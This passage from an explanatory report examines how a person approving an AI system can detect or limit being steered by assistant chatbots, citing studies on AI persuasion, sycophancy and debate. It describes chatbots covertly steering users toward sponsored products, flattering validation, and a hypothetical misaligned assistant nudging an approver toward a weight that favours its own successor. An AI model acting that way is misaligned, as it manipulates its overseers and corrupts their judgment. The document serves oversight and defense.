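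This check catches an approver who adjusts the weight to get the result they want, but not an assistant that makes everyone more cautious regardless of the options. It can also get in the way of honest reflection, because the approver may open the file, dislike the winner and realize that the weight was a mistake. A reasonable rule would let them revise the weight only if they give a written reason that someone else can read next to the original.

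### Warning the overseer

The best evidence for warnings comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that usually argued against their political views. Some first read a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may emphasize one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37 to 60%) without significantly reducing their general trust in AI. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue didn't significantly improve on the general warning.

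The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. The warning halved the change, but this was a reduction of only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the rest of the influence remained.

Warnings seem to work less well against flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot treated their behavior as justified. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but they were still about as convinced that they were in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends, as people who saw no banner.

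The researchers recruited 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. The two stronger labels had estimated effects of 0.08 and 0.09 on participants' belief that they were in the right, both in the hoped-for direction, with confidence intervals reaching about 0.20. The labels may have helped a little. Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the study also can't show what share of the chatbot's influence the labels removed.

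The two results are compatible because someone who expects a one-sided argument can think of replies to it, while praise contains no argument to reply to. An approver who hastily wrote down a weight of 0.60 would do better to keep it from the assistant, so that the assistant can't praise it.

Disclosing manipulation after someone has made a choice also does little to change it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes shopping experiments with 2,012 participants, in which chatbots steered people towards sponsored books, mostly without their noticing. When the researchers explained the manipulation afterwards, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes a similar pattern in earlier work, where disclosure changed how people rated AI-written content more readily than what they chose or shared.

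### Dividing the work and shuffling the questions

The approver can use one assistant for factual questions, such as how often A exceeds its permissions, and another for questions about value, withholding the approver's weight from the first and the systems' scores from the second. A values assistant that favors A is then less able to steer the approver toward a weight that helps A, because it lacks the scores needed to identify that weight.

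The separation also makes changes easier to trace. If the approver switches from B to A after talking only to the facts assistant, their expectations probably changed, not the weight they give each consideration. But an assistant with a built-in leaning can influence the approver without knowing the scores, and a misaligned assistant might guess that its own successor will be stronger on usefulness than on safety. The split is also inconvenient, because an approver who wants to know whether staff can undo a breach before deciding how much it matters has to keep switching between assistants.

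A person can write a balanced list of the questions about value, and a program can put them in random order, so that the assistant can't choose to ask about a breach just before the question that sets the weight. Order can still affect the answers, because a single approver hears the questions in only one order. The approver can partly test for this by answering the main swing question twice, once after the questions about breaches and once after those about delays.

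Comparing question orders across people also takes a large sample. Even the very large order effect in the 1950 survey about communist journalists would take about 28 people per order to detect reliably. Shuffling the questions also doesn't reveal any that were left off the list.

### Hearing both sides

An approver can ask one assistant to argue for giving more weight to usefulness and another to argue for giving more weight to safety. The evidence that opposing arguments help comes mostly from questions with right answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those whose views matched the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate between two AI systems, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a conversation with a single AI adviser.

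The single adviser is easy to outperform if it often argues for falsehoods. A harder test is whether opposing arguments help when people know which answer an AI actually gives and that it is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that tested this. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes.

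In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5 and answered again. The model answered these questions correctly 75% of the time. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

People were right about 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by always copying it. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could have been due to chance. But the arguments made people defer less to the model. On average, someone who started undecided would have ended up about 74% sure of the model's answer after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them.

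That caution made people who had read both arguments significantly more accurate when the model was wrong. But the model was usually right, so their stated probabilities were less accurate overall than those of people who trusted it more.

The researchers also read 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model changed its answer and supported the right one. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, combined information from different questions, or did both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work on a competently deceptive model.

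The second study gave people more time and better resources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time, and half also received the model's suggestions for checking them. People with the suggestions did no better, scoring 73% compared with 74% for people without them. The study had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about four questions out of 48. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help, so better ones might have worked.

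After their research, people became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. A separate group of ten, who did the research without seeing an AI answer, also scored 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 of the others. The group is too small to show that people do better without AI, but its score does show how little GPT-4's answer and 20 minutes of checking achieved together.

Both studies used old models and questions with correct answers, whereas an approver setting a weight has no answer key. They still give a practical reason to hear both cases before learning which one an assistant favors. Recchia and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can merely guess a model's view may be biased towards it, so hiding the verdict only partly prevents this bias.

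Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) come closer to studying value weights in *Robots in the moral loop*. After working with a robot or human adviser for three months, 62 American military cadets faced a dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They chose first alone, then after the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, and again after the adviser recommended minimizing civilian deaths.

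Thirty of the cadets changed their positions after the adviser's first recommendation, and 28 of those changed again after the opposite one. But only about half of the 30 returned to their original positions. About a third of all the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had started, and only one finished less protective, so the opposing cases didn't cancel out. Every cadet heard the case for civilians last, so it's unclear whether it had more influence because it was better or because it came last. An approver should read the two cases side by side, or toss a coin to decide which to read first.

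### What two assistants may have in common

Comparing assistants can reveal their differences but not a leaning they share. Suppose one assistant shifts an approver's weight by c + d₁ and another by c + d₂, where c is the shared leaning. The difference between the shifts is d₁ − d₂, so c cancels out. If c is −0.08, d₁ is +0.01 and d₂ is −0.01, the assistants move an approver's weight from 0.60 to 0.53 and 0.51, respectively. Both change the choice from A to B, and their similar results seem to confirm each other.

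Models probably share some leanings because they learn from similar data. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) summarizes research in which models' default values tended to match those of the United States and other Western, English-speaking or Protestant countries. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which gave models 116 short moral scenarios, found systematic differences between developers in how much weight their models gave to values such as care, fairness and loyalty. Using assistants from different developers will therefore expose some leanings.

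The clearest measurements concern mistakes about facts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If k equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

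Asking three models whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.77 removes only 8% of the error, while asking three people with ρ = 0.2 would remove 32%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as they improve, so asking several models may be becoming a weaker check.

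Overseers can detect a leaning that every model shares only by comparing people who used AI with people who didn't. The large test before use includes this comparison, and a single approver can make a similar one using the weight they wrote down at the start.

### Asking again, and asking someone else

Two weeks later, the approver sets the weight again without using AI or looking at the earlier numbers. This can catch a shift that fades quickly, like the one in Rahman and colleagues' study. It would miss most of a longer-lasting shift like the one in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Waiting longer would catch more, but many decisions have to be made sooner.

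Ordinary day-to-day variation in the approver's weight also limits what a retest can show. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between two days then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.03 ≈ 0.042, and would fall within about 0.08 of zero 95% of the time even if nothing had influenced the approver. A move from 0.50 to 0.57 would change the choice but fall within that range. Averaging three days before the conversation and three days at the retest reduces the margin to about 0.05.

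A colleague who reads the transcript can catch false statements, loaded summaries and missing topics. Before reading, the colleague should list what they think matters. The approver shouldn't tell them the final weight, since knowing it could bias them, as the AI's answers biased Recchia and colleagues' participants.

Suppose the colleague works in the office and notices that nobody mentioned the work of re-checking everything A does. When the testers include that work, A's usefulness falls from 90 to 85. At a weight of 0.60, B now wins 76 to 75, although the approver's values haven't changed.

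One transcript is weak evidence of a leaning. If an assistant asks four questions and is equally likely to ask each one about breaches or delays, all four will be about the same subject one time in eight. For eight questions, the figure is one in 128. The colleague may also find the assistant's arguments as convincing as the approver did. Having another AI read the transcript is cheaper, but that AI may share the assistant's leaning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep a human judge, at least when the alternative is a weaker model.

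### Systems A and B, from start to finish

Suppose testers ran a trial with 800 people, half of whom set their weights without the assistant, and found that the assistant raised the weight on usefulness by 0.02 on average. The approver sets a weight on three separate days, averaging 0.50, and writes down their reasons and any minimum scores (here, none). The scores stay in the sealed file. After reading a warning, the approver answers a balanced list of questions in random order and reaches 0.52. They then read the two opposing cases side by side and settle on 0.51.

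A colleague finds nothing missing from the transcript, and the retest also averages 0.51. The approver opens the file. B wins 77.35 to 75.3 and would have won with every weight along the way.

Now suppose the same approver starts at 0.50 but reaches 0.60 in the conversation, mainly because they had never thought about the people who go without help. They are at 0.59 after reading both cases, and the colleague finds the questions balanced and the facts correct. Two weeks later, the retest averages 0.54. A wins by 77.7 to 76.15 at 0.59, but B wins by 76.9 to 76.2 at 0.54.

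If the approver's answers vary as much as in the earlier example, the rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is too large to be ordinary variation, but the fall from 0.59 to 0.54 is not. The fall could mean that the assistant's influence wore off, that the approver forgot a good argument, or that their answers simply vary from day to day. An overseer also can't use the large test's average rise of 0.02 to work out how much of this approver's rise the assistant caused or whether it was an improvement.

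The approver can reread their reasons. If they still think they were wrong to ignore the people who go without help, some increase should stand, but they can't tell from that reason whether the weight should be 0.54 or 0.59. If system D is available, they don't need to know, because D has the highest total at every weight between 0.50 and 0.60.

If D isn't available, the approver needs a fallback that they wrote before opening the file, such as choosing whichever system they could more easily replace later. That would probably mean B, since the office can switch to A next year but can't undo a serious breach. This fallback is also a value judgment, because it favors caution. By the approver's scoring, though, choosing the wrong system would matter little. B scores 2 points lower than A if the approver's weight should have been 0.60, and A scores 2.5 points lower than B if it should have been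 0.50.
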